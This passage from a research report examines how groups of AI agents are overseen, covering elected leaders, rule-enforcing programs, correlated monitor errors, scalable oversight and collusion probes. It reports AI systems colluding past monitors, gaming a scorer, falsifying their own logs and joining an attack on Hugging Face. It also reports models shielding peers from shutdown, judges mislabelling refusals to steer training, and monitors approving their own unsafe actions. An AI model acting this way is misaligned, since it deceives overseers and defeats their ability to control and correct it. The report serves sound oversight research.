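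Groups with elections lasted 128.6 percent longer than groups without a leader and caught 55.4 percent more fish. Compared with groups under a permanent leader, they lasted 35.5 percent longer and caught 16.7 percent more, but this advantage depended on who the permanent leader was. In one set of runs with GPT-4o, groups with elections caught 179 units on average, compared with 221 under a permanent leader whose goal was the group's success and 101 under a competitive one. Elections therefore mainly protected groups from keeping a bad leader. Competitive candidates often received no votes, so the voters seem to have recognised them from their policies.

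In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave the leader more power. In each round, five agents received 20 tokens each and decided how many to put into a common pool, which grew by 60 percent before everyone shared it equally. A manager saw each contribution and could spend tokens to punish or reward the others. Having a manager made a large difference to some models, such as Grok 3, which contributed in 16 percent of cases without one but always contributed when a manager could punish it.

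The agents voted on the manager every five rounds but rarely replaced it. Single-model groups kept the same manager in all 27 elections, and mixed groups changed theirs in 4 of 48. Managers could vote for themselves, and the challengers split the other votes. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that the elections barely functioned. But nearly all agents in the mixed groups were contributing by then, so they may have had little reason to want a new manager. The manager also could not take tokens for itself, unlike the leaders in the Delegation Dilemma.

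When the elected manager received five extra tokens per round, three models that had never traded favours for votes began to do so in private messages, and two others did so more often. Only GPT-4o made no such deals. Agents also became somewhat less honest when those punished no longer learned who had punished them. GPT-4o, for instance, went from breaking none of its promises about contributions to breaking 2.4 percent of them. Each set-up ran only five times, so small differences like this one could be due to chance.

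*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) studied agents that could neither vote nor leave. Four agents drew on a shared pool for up to 12 rounds. In some games they were equals, while in others one agent, the king, chose last and could take everything left. GPT-5 agents kept the pool going in all five runs as equals but lost it in all five under a king. GPT-4o agents kept it going in every run under both arrangements. As with Luna and Sol, the result depended on which model held the power.

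### Overseers that follow published rules

Agents might avoid a self-interested leader by choosing a program with fixed rules to lead them. In terms of the Delegation Dilemma, such a program gains nothing from exploitation, so d is zero and the group's size has no upper limit.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested fixed rules as a way to stop collusion. In their simulated markets, two AI agents each ran a company and decided how much to make of two products. The companies could raise their profits by dividing the market, with each making mostly one product. The researchers compared three arrangements, with 90 runs of each:

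| Arrangement | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| No rules against collusion | 50.0% |
| A written ban in the agents' instructions | 44.4% |
| Published rules that a program enforced | 5.6% |

The program checked the companies' output for signs of collusion, using fixed thresholds and no AI. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35 to 100 percent of a round's profit, and finally a suspension from the market. Over the 90 runs, it issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. Companies that stopped dividing the market could return to good standing. These penalties closely resemble Ostrom's graduated sanctions, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use essentially her condition for deterrence.

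The ban and the enforced rules both told the agents not to collude, so the large difference in results suggests that the penalties caused most of the reduction in collusion. However, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured collusion with much the same statistics that the program used to detect it, so some agents may have learned to keep prices high while staying below the program's thresholds. The researchers acknowledge that agents could game fixed thresholds. The companies also could not opt out of the rules or move to a market with weaker ones.

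*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents had a choice about their oversight. Eighteen agents traded three goods, and either side of a trade could take the other's goods without delivering its own. The agents voted on the rules for a mediator, a program that could carry out trades for them, and then decided separately for each trade whether to use it. If both sides used it, neither could cheat. During the 200-round experiment, the researchers added 16 agents that always cheated.

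Agents used the mediator for 57.8 percent of trades, and honest agents earned an average of 1,556 units each. They earned 1,288 under a program that fined and suspended cheats, and 1,209 when they could only talk to one another. They did worst, at 685, when they had to spend their own earnings to punish cheats. Ng and Shen attribute this to agents leaving the punishment to others, the problem that Elster described. But they ran each arrangement only once, with a single model, so the exact ranking may change with more runs or other models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in simpler games and also found mediators among the most effective arrangements, along with contracts that pay agents for cooperating.

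Some agents choose to have no enforcement. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let seven agents choose in every round between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and a group without sanctions. GPT-4o chose the group with sanctions 97.5 percent of the time, but o1-mini, an early reasoning model, chose it only 28 percent of the time. In a similar experiment with people, 92.9 percent chose sanctions by the end. One version of o3-mini, also a reasoning model, always chose sanctions, and all of these models are now old.

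A mediator with fixed rules still needs someone to write the rules and run it. In these experiments the researchers did both, and they had no stake in the trades. A marketplace that ran a mediator could profit from writing rules that favoured its own products, and its users' protection would again depend on being able to leave.

### From games to deployed agents

The Delegation Dilemma simulations mainly show that the threat of leaving does not reliably stop leaders from exploiting members. They did so about half the time, even though members always detected exploitation and left. Real overseers can often hide what they do, which would weaken the threat further. But real agents may be able to warn one another, and their operators can sue, complain to a regulator or write a contract that limits the overseer's powers.

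The exploitation rates are much weaker evidence of how often deployed agents would abuse their power. The researchers told every agent to maximise its own payoff and called exploitation "alternative treatment". Economic experiments often use neutral wording to avoid hinting at the right answer, but a model that has learned to treat people fairly might not recognise "alternative treatment" as unfair. An operator's instructions would also usually include goals other than profit.

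In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents shared a fishery and could write, vote on and enact their own laws as short computer programs. When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that survived without anyone starving was 75 percent with self-government and 52.5 percent without it, though this difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. When fish were too scarce to feed everyone, self-government made no clear difference. In a separate test, a small change in wording had a very large effect on how agents voted on a law that would remove them from the group. Between 2.5 and 91 percent of the votes were in favour, depending on a single sentence added to the agents' instructions.

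The games also make leaving easier than it often is in practice. An agent in the Delegation Dilemma can act alone for a fixed cost of 1 per round, whereas a seller that leaves Amazon loses access to its customers there and may lose the reputation it built. An agent's operator would also normally choose the platform or overseer, and the operator's interests may differ from those of the people the agent serves. If a lenient overseer lets pricing agents collude, their operators have a strong incentive to stay.

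## Do AI monitors miss the same things as the agents they watch?

An AI monitor can fail to recognise a violation even if no one has corrupted it. If it runs on the same model as the agent that committed the violation, the agent may not recognise the violation either. A marketplace could add a second and a third monitor to reduce this risk, but how much they help depends on whether the monitors make mistakes on different cases.

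Suppose three monitors look for undeclared agents, each misses 10 percent of them, and an alarm from any one monitor is enough to catch an agent. If the monitors' errors are independent, all three miss the same agent only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 percent of the time. But suppose all three always miss the same 5 percent of undeclared agents, perhaps because these agents scroll and pause like a human shopper. Each monitor still misses 10 percent overall, but together they miss about 5 percent, fifty times as many as with independent errors.

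In general, let m be each monitor's miss rate, b the share of violations in the common blind spot and n the number of monitors. If their other errors are independent, the share that all of them miss is b + (1 − b) × ((m − b)/(1 − b))ⁿ. With three monitors, the second term is about 0.01 percent. The first term, b, doesn't depend on n, so a hundred monitors would still miss 5 percent.

Two systems have correlated errors when they are wrong on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Researchers usually measure this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the systems are always wrong together. By a standard formula, n monitors with an average correlation of ρ carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. In the example, ρ is about 0.47, so the three monitors are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. However many similar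 monitors the marketplace adds, they can never be equivalent to more than 1/ρ, or about 2.1.

Laffont wanted regulators whose findings overlap, because neither could then safely take a bribe to hide what he found. But the same overlap makes the second regulator nearly useless for catching honest mistakes, since he tends to miss what the first one misses.

### How alike are the mistakes?

Most measurements come from language models answering exam questions or grading other models' answers. Watching an agent at work is a different task, so these figures are only a rough guide to AI monitors.

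Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. In a set of 71 models, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a separate set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. (The Australian report by Reid and colleagues gives the 60 percent figure for all 350-plus models, but it applies only to the set of 71.) Models from the same company were more likely to choose the same wrong answer, and so were more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

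Judges show the same pattern. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. By the formula above, the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8 percent of the time. Some of these items are ambiguous, so an answer counted as wrong may only differ from the majority view.

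Better models seem to share more of their mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models using a measure that allows for the agreement their accuracy alone would produce. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes became, even across developers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same with much newer models. Their judges had to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs:

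| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| These three, three Gemini models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

When one of the leading judges is wrong, another is also wrong about 60 percent of the time, given an error rate of 8 percent and a correlation of 0.56 between their errors. The leading models still make far fewer mistakes than the small ones, so the small models' independence is not a good reason to prefer them. But agreement among the leading models is much weaker evidence that they are right than it seems. Hossain and colleagues tested whether the leading models were failing together because some questions were harder, and found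 that difficulty, as measured by the small models' errors, explained little of the correlation.

Not every study finds such strong overlap. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12 over 62 tasks, compared with 0.90 for a group of other models. The correlation therefore depends on the models and the task, so an operator can't assume that a figure from someone else's test applies to its own system.

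### Judges that favour their own work

A monitor may also rate work that resembles its own too highly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

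Hiding the names did not reduce the bias, which was slightly larger with names hidden (1.24 places) than with names shown (1.15) on the same 200 questions. Removing the grading criteria also made little difference. Ansari and colleagues think the judges respond to features such as style and formatting. The study shows that judges disagree about their own work, but it does not show how often they are wrong about it, because doctors had not finished rating the answers.

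Judges also favour other models from their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four families of models, and no model judged its own answers. A family's answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. Much of this gap was associated with how easily judges could predict the text, and they found text from their own family easier to predict. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model as 71 percent correct and a Llama model as 67 percent correct, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test. However, the biases were small in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement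 Learning* (2026), and one Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family than the other judges were.

These studies are mostly about quality, but leniency also affects safety. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as monitors of their own actions, showing them the same action either in a fresh conversation or in the one where they had just taken it. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve an unsafe change to a program when they had just written it. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 right after leaking them.

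Simply telling a model that it had written something did not have this effect. The bias was strongest when the model had just produced the action itself, and much weaker when another model or a person had produced it. Developers often test monitors on a fixed set of examples from other sources, so they may overrate a monitor that will be checking its own actions. An operator can easily remedy this by sending each action to a new conversation for review.

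### One base model and one opinion

Reid and colleagues describe two ways a group of agents can settle on the same wrong answer. One is "model monoculture", where the agents have the same base model, similar training or the same instructions. A company might run one copy of a model to process insurance claims, another to check them and a third to audit the checks. If the model misreads a clause in the policy, all three copies may misread it, and the company will take their agreement as confirmation.

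The second is "conformity bias". Developers train language models to be agreeable to users, and in a group this can make the models defer to each other's apparent conclusions. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 percent of violations independently, so that together they miss 1 percent. If the second instead sees the first one's verdict, and drops half of its correct objections when the first has reported nothing wrong, together they miss 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or 5.5 percent. The pressure to agree is even stronger on any later monitor that sees two reports of "nothing wrong".

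Deference is easier to fix than a shared blind spot, because the second monitor did notice the violation. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents give their first answers without seeing anyone else's, and that operators vary the speaking order. An operator can also instruct one agent to argue against the majority, or shorten the discussion, since false agreement tends to build up over several rounds. These measures don't help if every monitor has missed the violation.

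### Chains in which weaker systems oversee stronger ones

Another proposal puts monitors in a chain instead of side by side, for cases where an agent is much more capable than any monitor people trust. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Each layer is weaker than the one it checks, unlike in an irrigation system, where a higher body usually has more power than the guards below it.

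Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such a chain would work. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping its control:

- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the overseer has to pick the right one.
- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among the players.
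- In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for sabotage hidden in a program.
- In Wargames, the overseer tries to keep an AI from escaping from a fictional company.

The researchers used the results to give each model two Elo ratings, as used in chess, one as overseer and one as opponent. If the overseer's rating is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent has a one in eleven chance of winning. The researchers then worked out how fast each rating rises with a model's general ability, which they measured using data from a website where people vote on models' answers.

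A chain of n steps divides the gap in general ability into n equal parts. Every step must succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Each extra step makes every contest easier but adds another chance to fail. The table applies the formula to a gap of 800 points, assuming that both ratings rise point for point with general ability.

| Steps in the chain | Overseer beats an equally able opponent 99% of the time | Overseer beats an equally able opponent 50% of the time |
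|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 83% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 88% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 85% | Less than 0.01% |

A chain helps, up to a point, when the task favours the overseer, and makes matters worse when it does not. Estimated success rates in the actual games were low. At a gap of 400 points, with the best number of steps, they were 51.7 percent for Debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent for Wargames. Even the Debate rate is barely better than chance, because the judge has only two answers to choose from. Success generally fell as the gap grew. In Backdoor Code, opponents gained more from extra ability than overseers did, so beyond a certain gap a single step was best. In the other three games, overseers gained more, and the best number of steps rose with the gap.

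The models are now old, and they deceived their overseers because the researchers told them to. Engels and colleagues also tested only single steps and multiplied the results, which assumes that the steps are independent. Correlated errors may not lower the overall chance of success, because every step has to succeed and failures concentrated in the same attempts ruin fewer attempts than failures spread across many. But one bad step may make the next more likely to fail. In a study by Barrak that Reid and colleagues cite, one agent planned, a second carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

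### Buying monitors from different developers

The most obvious remedy is to use monitors from several developers. This should work fairly well against favouritism, because the agent's work is likely to be less familiar to a monitor from another model family. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a balanced panel's mix of families altered 18.5 percent of its decisions.

The evidence that using monitors with different origins removes shared blind spots is much weaker. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) likewise found that small models from the same family did not make detectably more similar errors than models from different families. Jha (2026) tested 24 monitors on sabotaged code in *Decorrelation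 Is Not Complementarity* and found no detectable gain from mixing models with different origins.

Mixing strong and weak models increased independence more (see the last row of the earlier table), but the weak models also voted wrongly. Adding them and the Gemini models to the three leading judges lowered the accuracy of the majority vote from 93.3 to 91.5 percent on general questions, but raised it from 68.0 to 71.3 percent on 300 pairs of answers from a safety dataset.

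Each extra monitor costs money to run, and an operator may have to show its agents' logs to another company. The benefit of adding monitors also shrinks quickly. In Kohli's panel, five judges supplied 90 percent as much independent information as all nine.

A vote can also overrule the panel members that are right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. A marketplace could instead act on any single alarm, as in the example of the three monitors. But if each monitor independently accuses 2 percent of honest agents, the three together will accuse almost 6 percent.

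### Giving the monitor something to check against

Giving monitors better evidence can help more than adding another monitor. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) asked three small models from different developers to spot false claims without looking anything up. When a claim had a wrong number, all three accepted it 3.1 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. When it had a wrong name, they did so 18.1 times as often. After the researchers gave the same models a trusted reference for each claim, they saw no more cases where all three accepted a false one.

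Someone has to supply those references, and good ones may be hard to find. When Zhou and Lin used a simple search instead, the panel still accepted fewer false claims, but also fewer true ones. To save money, an operator could first test the panel on known cases and pay for references only if its members' errors overlap. In one control test, this avoided looking up about 28 percent of claims but raised false acceptances by 0.4 percentage points.

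Some checks need no language model. A program can compare an agent's spending with its limit, or the goods it ordered with the goods that arrived, and a familiar writing style doesn't affect the result. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), even a weak AI judge reached 100 percent on one kind of failure when it had the right evidence and an explicit rule. It only had to check whether one field matched across two runs of the same request. Running a request twice takes extra computing time, and many breaches can't be detected by comparing one field. A program also has its own blind spots, since pricing agents might learn to stay below its thresholds.

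### Having people read a random sample

People's mistakes seem to overlap less than those of AI models. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the measure that gave Kohli's nine AI judges a value of about two. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, whereas earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3.

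The sample has to include cases that the AI monitors passed. People who read only the flagged cases can find a monitor's false alarms, but not the problems it missed. For example, people could estimate how much Anthropic's scan for break-ins missed by reading a random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts it did not flag.

Reading random actions works well for finding common violations, but it is far too slow to be the main safeguard against rare, catastrophic ones. If one action in 100 is a violation that the monitors miss, a reviewer who reads 300 random actions has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. At two minutes per action, this takes ten hours. If only one in 10,000 is such a violation, the same chance requires reading about 30,000 actions, which takes 1,000 hours, and the reviewer must recognise the violation when it appears.

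An operator can use the same readings to decide whether a panel is worth paying for. Once people have labelled a few hundred cases, the operator can see which ones each monitor got wrong and calculate how correlated those errors are for its own agents. Zhou and Lin used 150 false claims at a time to decide whether a panel's agreement was safe to rely on. They warn that the result may no longer hold when the claims change, so the operator would have to repeat the test.

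## Can AI monitors collude with the agents they watch or be captured by them?

Suppose three pricing agents on a marketplace collude to keep their prices high, and the marketplace's AI monitor reports nothing. The agents may have hidden their agreement from the monitor. The monitor may have detected the collusion and concealed it. Or the marketplace may have set the monitor to raise few alarms because it earns a commission on the high prices.

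These problems need different remedies, and most of the evidence concerns collusion among agents, which researchers have observed in simulated markets and committees and, in 2026, in a real incident. The evidence that monitors cover for the agents they watch comes from staged experiments. For leniency imposed by the owner, there are economic models, studies of human auditors and a few incidents, but little experimental work on AI monitors.

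### Agents that collude past a monitor

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the automated scorer into passing them.

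METR found that some of these agents, without being bribed, took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, just to learn something useful to the group. Agents that had seen a forbidden answer often believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one that concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The threat of a penalty can't deter an agent that expects the penalty whatever it does. The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own conduct, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

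Telling agents they are being watched may do little to prevent collusion. In an experiment in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), two copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open-weight model, set prices for rival companies over 300 rounds. Each unit cost $1 to make. Full competition would have led to a price of $1.47, and a monopoly would have charged $1.93. Collusion was measured by the "profit gain", which is 0 at the profits expected under full competition and 1 at monopoly profits. In some runs, the instructions added that the government was monitoring the agents' behaviour, their thoughts or both.

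| Agents' instructions | No notice | Behaviour monitored | Thoughts monitored | Both monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| The same, with a hint that cooperation pays | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| The same, with an order to collude | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

The notice reduced collusion slightly in some cases, but the results varied so much between runs that even the drop from 0.44 to 0.28 could be due to chance. In one case the notice nearly doubled collusion, from 0.32 to 0.62. That increase is hard to dismiss, but one odd result among nine comparisons is weak evidence that such notices backfire.

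The notice was only a sentence, and no penalty followed. The researchers also added a "warden", another copy of the same model that could fine the companies. With two companies, the profit gain barely changed, from 0.44 to 0.39. With three, it rose from 0.15 to 0.31, which could again be chance. The warden had instructions to fine as little as possible, which may explain its weak effect. The program with fixed thresholds that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested did much better, though in a different kind of market. Larger models may also respond better to instructions. GPT-5.4 stopped colluding when the researchers told it to avoid collusion, while the DeepSeek model raised its prices further.

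The DeepSeek agents' reasoning would have revealed little to a monitor about how collusive they were. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less collusive, and the profit gain ranged from 0.01 to 0.78. Across that range, another copy of the model read the agents' reasoning and estimated the chance of collusion at 32 to 34 percent. A panel of seven models could not track the change either.

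### What collusion probes detect

If the words reveal so little, a monitor could use a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity while the model writes. Rose and colleagues built probes that distinguished colluding groups of agents from honest ones almost perfectly. But in their tests, every colluder had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting the instruction alone.

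In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026), committees of three to eight copies of the model Qwen3-14B discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between two options. The evidence favoured one option, and some members had secret instructions to push the other. Mohsin and Rahman also added refusers, which received the same secret instructions plus a sentence saying that they had decided not to go along.

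The researchers scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen colluder as more suspicious than a randomly chosen refuser. A perfect probe scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. They also removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model processed, to see what the probe could detect without them.

| Probe | AUROC with the instruction | AUROC without it | Attempts caught at 1% false alarms |
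|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, trained on colluders and honest agents | 0.46 | Not given | 6% |
| Trained with refusers among the honest agents | 1.00 | 0.61 | 86% |
| Trained on agents that chose freely | 0.93 | 0.73 | 19%, or 45% with more honest examples |

The earlier design could not tell colluders from refusers at all. A probe trained on refusers scored 1.00, mostly because it had learned to recognise the text they had received. Its score fell to 0.61 when that text was removed, though some of the drop may have come from showing the probe unfamiliar input. In repeats with other models and a second task, the score fell less, to between 0.75 and 0.80.

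The last probe in the table came from a fairer comparison, in which all the agents received the same invitation to collude and each decided whether to join. This probe kept more of its accuracy without the instruction, so the agents' internal activity seems to reflect their decisions. But the probe still missed more than half of the attempts when false alarms had to be rare.

A platform that suspended every agent a probe flagged could punish agents for receiving a corrupt offer they had turned down. A probe that detects instructions is still useful when the monitor cannot see them, for instance when an outsider has slipped one into an agent's input. Mohsin and Rahman also trained some agents to pursue a collusive goal without any instruction. The probe trained with refusers almost always scored those agents higher than honest ones, but at its usual threshold it falsely flagged at least a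 fifth of the honest runs.

Reading the public discussion was a poor alternative. In 57 percent of attempts, no colluder argued for the target option before the vote, so there was nothing to find. Two AI judges reached an AUROC of 0.97 when they read the discussion after the vote, but only 0.67 when they had to decide beforehand. A simple rule that flagged any committee with a vote for the wrong option scored 0.99, but it could not be used until votes had been cast.

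Probes also require access to the model's internal activity, which usually only the developer has if the model is closed. When Mohsin and Rahman warned agents about the monitoring, the share of collusion attempts it caught fell from 87 to 71 percent, and to 55 percent when they also told colluders to evade it. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. It is still unknown whether probes can detect collusion that no one asked for.

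### Monitors that side with the agents they watch

A human monitor usually has to be rewarded more for silence than for reporting, but an AI monitor may stay silent without any reward because it may already prefer the outcome. Suppose a company runs its purchasing agent and its monitor on the same model. The agent breaks a spending rule that it thinks harms customers, and the monitor reads the agent's reasons, finds them convincing, and doesn't report the violation. An investigator looking for a deal between the two would find nothing, because they exchanged no favours or messages.

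A model might also protect other AI systems because they are AI systems. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that all of them sometimes acted to save another model from shutdown. No one had told them to protect the other model, and they had only learned about their past dealings with it.

*Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* describes one test in which a model had to score a peer's answers, and company policy was to shut down any agent that scored below a threshold, such as 80. The peer's true score was too low, so an honest report would have led to its shutdown. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes another test, in which a fictional company told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server that held the peer's files. Some models copied the files elsewhere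 instead of deleting them.

Rates of such behaviour reached 99 percent in some conditions. It was more common when the peer had been cooperative, but models protected uncooperative peers too. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that some models graded honestly only when they thought people were watching.

A replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, supports the basic finding but not the idea that AI systems are loyal to one another. The researchers tested five of the original models and mostly found the same pattern, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 percentage points. They then replaced the peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. On the whole, the four models in this test protected the employee about as much as an AI peer. The models may simply be reluctant to end the job or existence of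 someone with a good record.

Other results are also evidence against a single drive to protect AI. In the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models generally protected peers more than larger ones did. More reasoning increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. The researchers did not identify a cause. The scenarios were artificial, and a model may act differently if it suspects a test. Still, a monitor that spares everyone it likes would be of little use to a marketplace, whether or not it favours AI.

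*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of a monitor siding with an agent. The study used 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as one to help with mass surveillance. Other models then judged whether it had followed its operator's instructions. The correct answer was always no, but the judges also learned that transcripts labeled "no" would serve as negative examples in training, which would discourage future models from refusing.

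Claude judges often gave the wrong label, at rates of 86 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, 74 percent for Opus 4.8 and 62 percent for Opus 4.6. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the correct label would encourage refusals, the rate fell to 17 percent for Mythos Preview and 3 percent for Opus 4.8. The transcripts were the same, so the difference came from the effect the judges expected their labels to have. Some judges wrote in their reasoning that the model had refused, and then labelled it as compliant.

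When Lynch and colleagues clarified the rules to say that even an ethical refusal counted as non-compliance, the rates of wrong labels fell to between 7 and 23 percent, and several judges declined to give a label. Under the original rules, adding an official option to decline also reduced wrong labels, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave them 27 percent of the time and Opus 4.8 did so 17 percent of the time.

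Judges from other developers gave wrong labels far less often, from 1 percent of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14 percent for Kimi K2.6. This comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models were likely to care about, and the model being judged was always a Claude model. The Claude judges may have been protecting a model from the same family, or they may have approved of the refusal and would have defended it in any model. If they approved of the refusal, switching to a monitor from another developer might not solve the problem, because that monitor could share the same values.

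### Monitors that their owners make lenient

An owner can weaken a monitor even if the monitor has no motive of its own. Suppose a marketplace's monitor gives every trade a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and raises an alarm at 70, which produces 50 alarms a day. When staff confirm an alarm, the marketplace usually suspends the seller and loses commission. If the marketplace raises the threshold to 90, it might get only five alarms a day. Each one may still be justified, and only someone who can see the scores below 90 will know what the marketplace has chosen to overlook.

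Even an honest monitor is of little use if its owner doesn't act on what it finds. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. They decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Hugging Face attack began two weeks later. The decision looks more like a misjudgment than a deliberate favour to the agents.

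The owner also decides where to use its monitors. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the safeguards in the company's products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Apparently the company had not applied them to this internal test.

Outside investigators face a milder version of the same pressure. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models in this investigation. It acknowledged worrying that its report might discourage AI companies from inviting investigators after future incidents. This worry influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions, though METR stood by its conclusions.

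### Anti-collusion tools for AI monitors

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, by Idowu and colleagues, adapts anti-cartel tools to groups of AI agents. It mainly covers collusion among the agents themselves, and some of the tools work less well on a monitor that colludes with the agents it watches.

Penalties are the most familiar tool against collusion. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for coordinating prices. A developer could lower a monitor's reward in training whenever it hides a violation, or an operator could restrict what the monitor may do. In simulations by Chica and colleagues, cited by Idowu and colleagues, collusion among simple pricing algorithms almost disappeared as the penalty grew. Those algorithms learned from each penalty, but a trained language model usually doesn't change unless someone retrains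 it.

It is also hard to know whom to penalise. As with a human guard, an empty report does not show whether the monitor missed a violation or covered it up. The fault may also lie with the developer that trained the monitor, the operator that wrote its instructions or the owner that set its threshold. A developer could escape a bad record by releasing the monitor under a new name, which is the identity problem that already weakens bans on agents. If penalties for silence are too harsh, the monitor may start to flag honest cooperation.

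Leniency programmes reward the first member of a cartel to confess. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel it belonged to. A platform could likewise promise immunity to either a monitor or the agent it watches, whichever reports a corrupt deal first. Each would then risk being reported by the other. Banerjee proposed protecting the first pricing agent to break from collusion by guaranteeing its revenue if its rivals punish it for undercutting them.

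Offering immunity for confessing depends on the two sides being rivals who know they have a deal. Two copies of the same model may make the same choice and both stay silent. The Claude judges that gave wrong labels had no deal to confess, so immunity would have offered them nothing. Idowu and colleagues point out that agents could also exploit the programme by taking turns to collude and confess.

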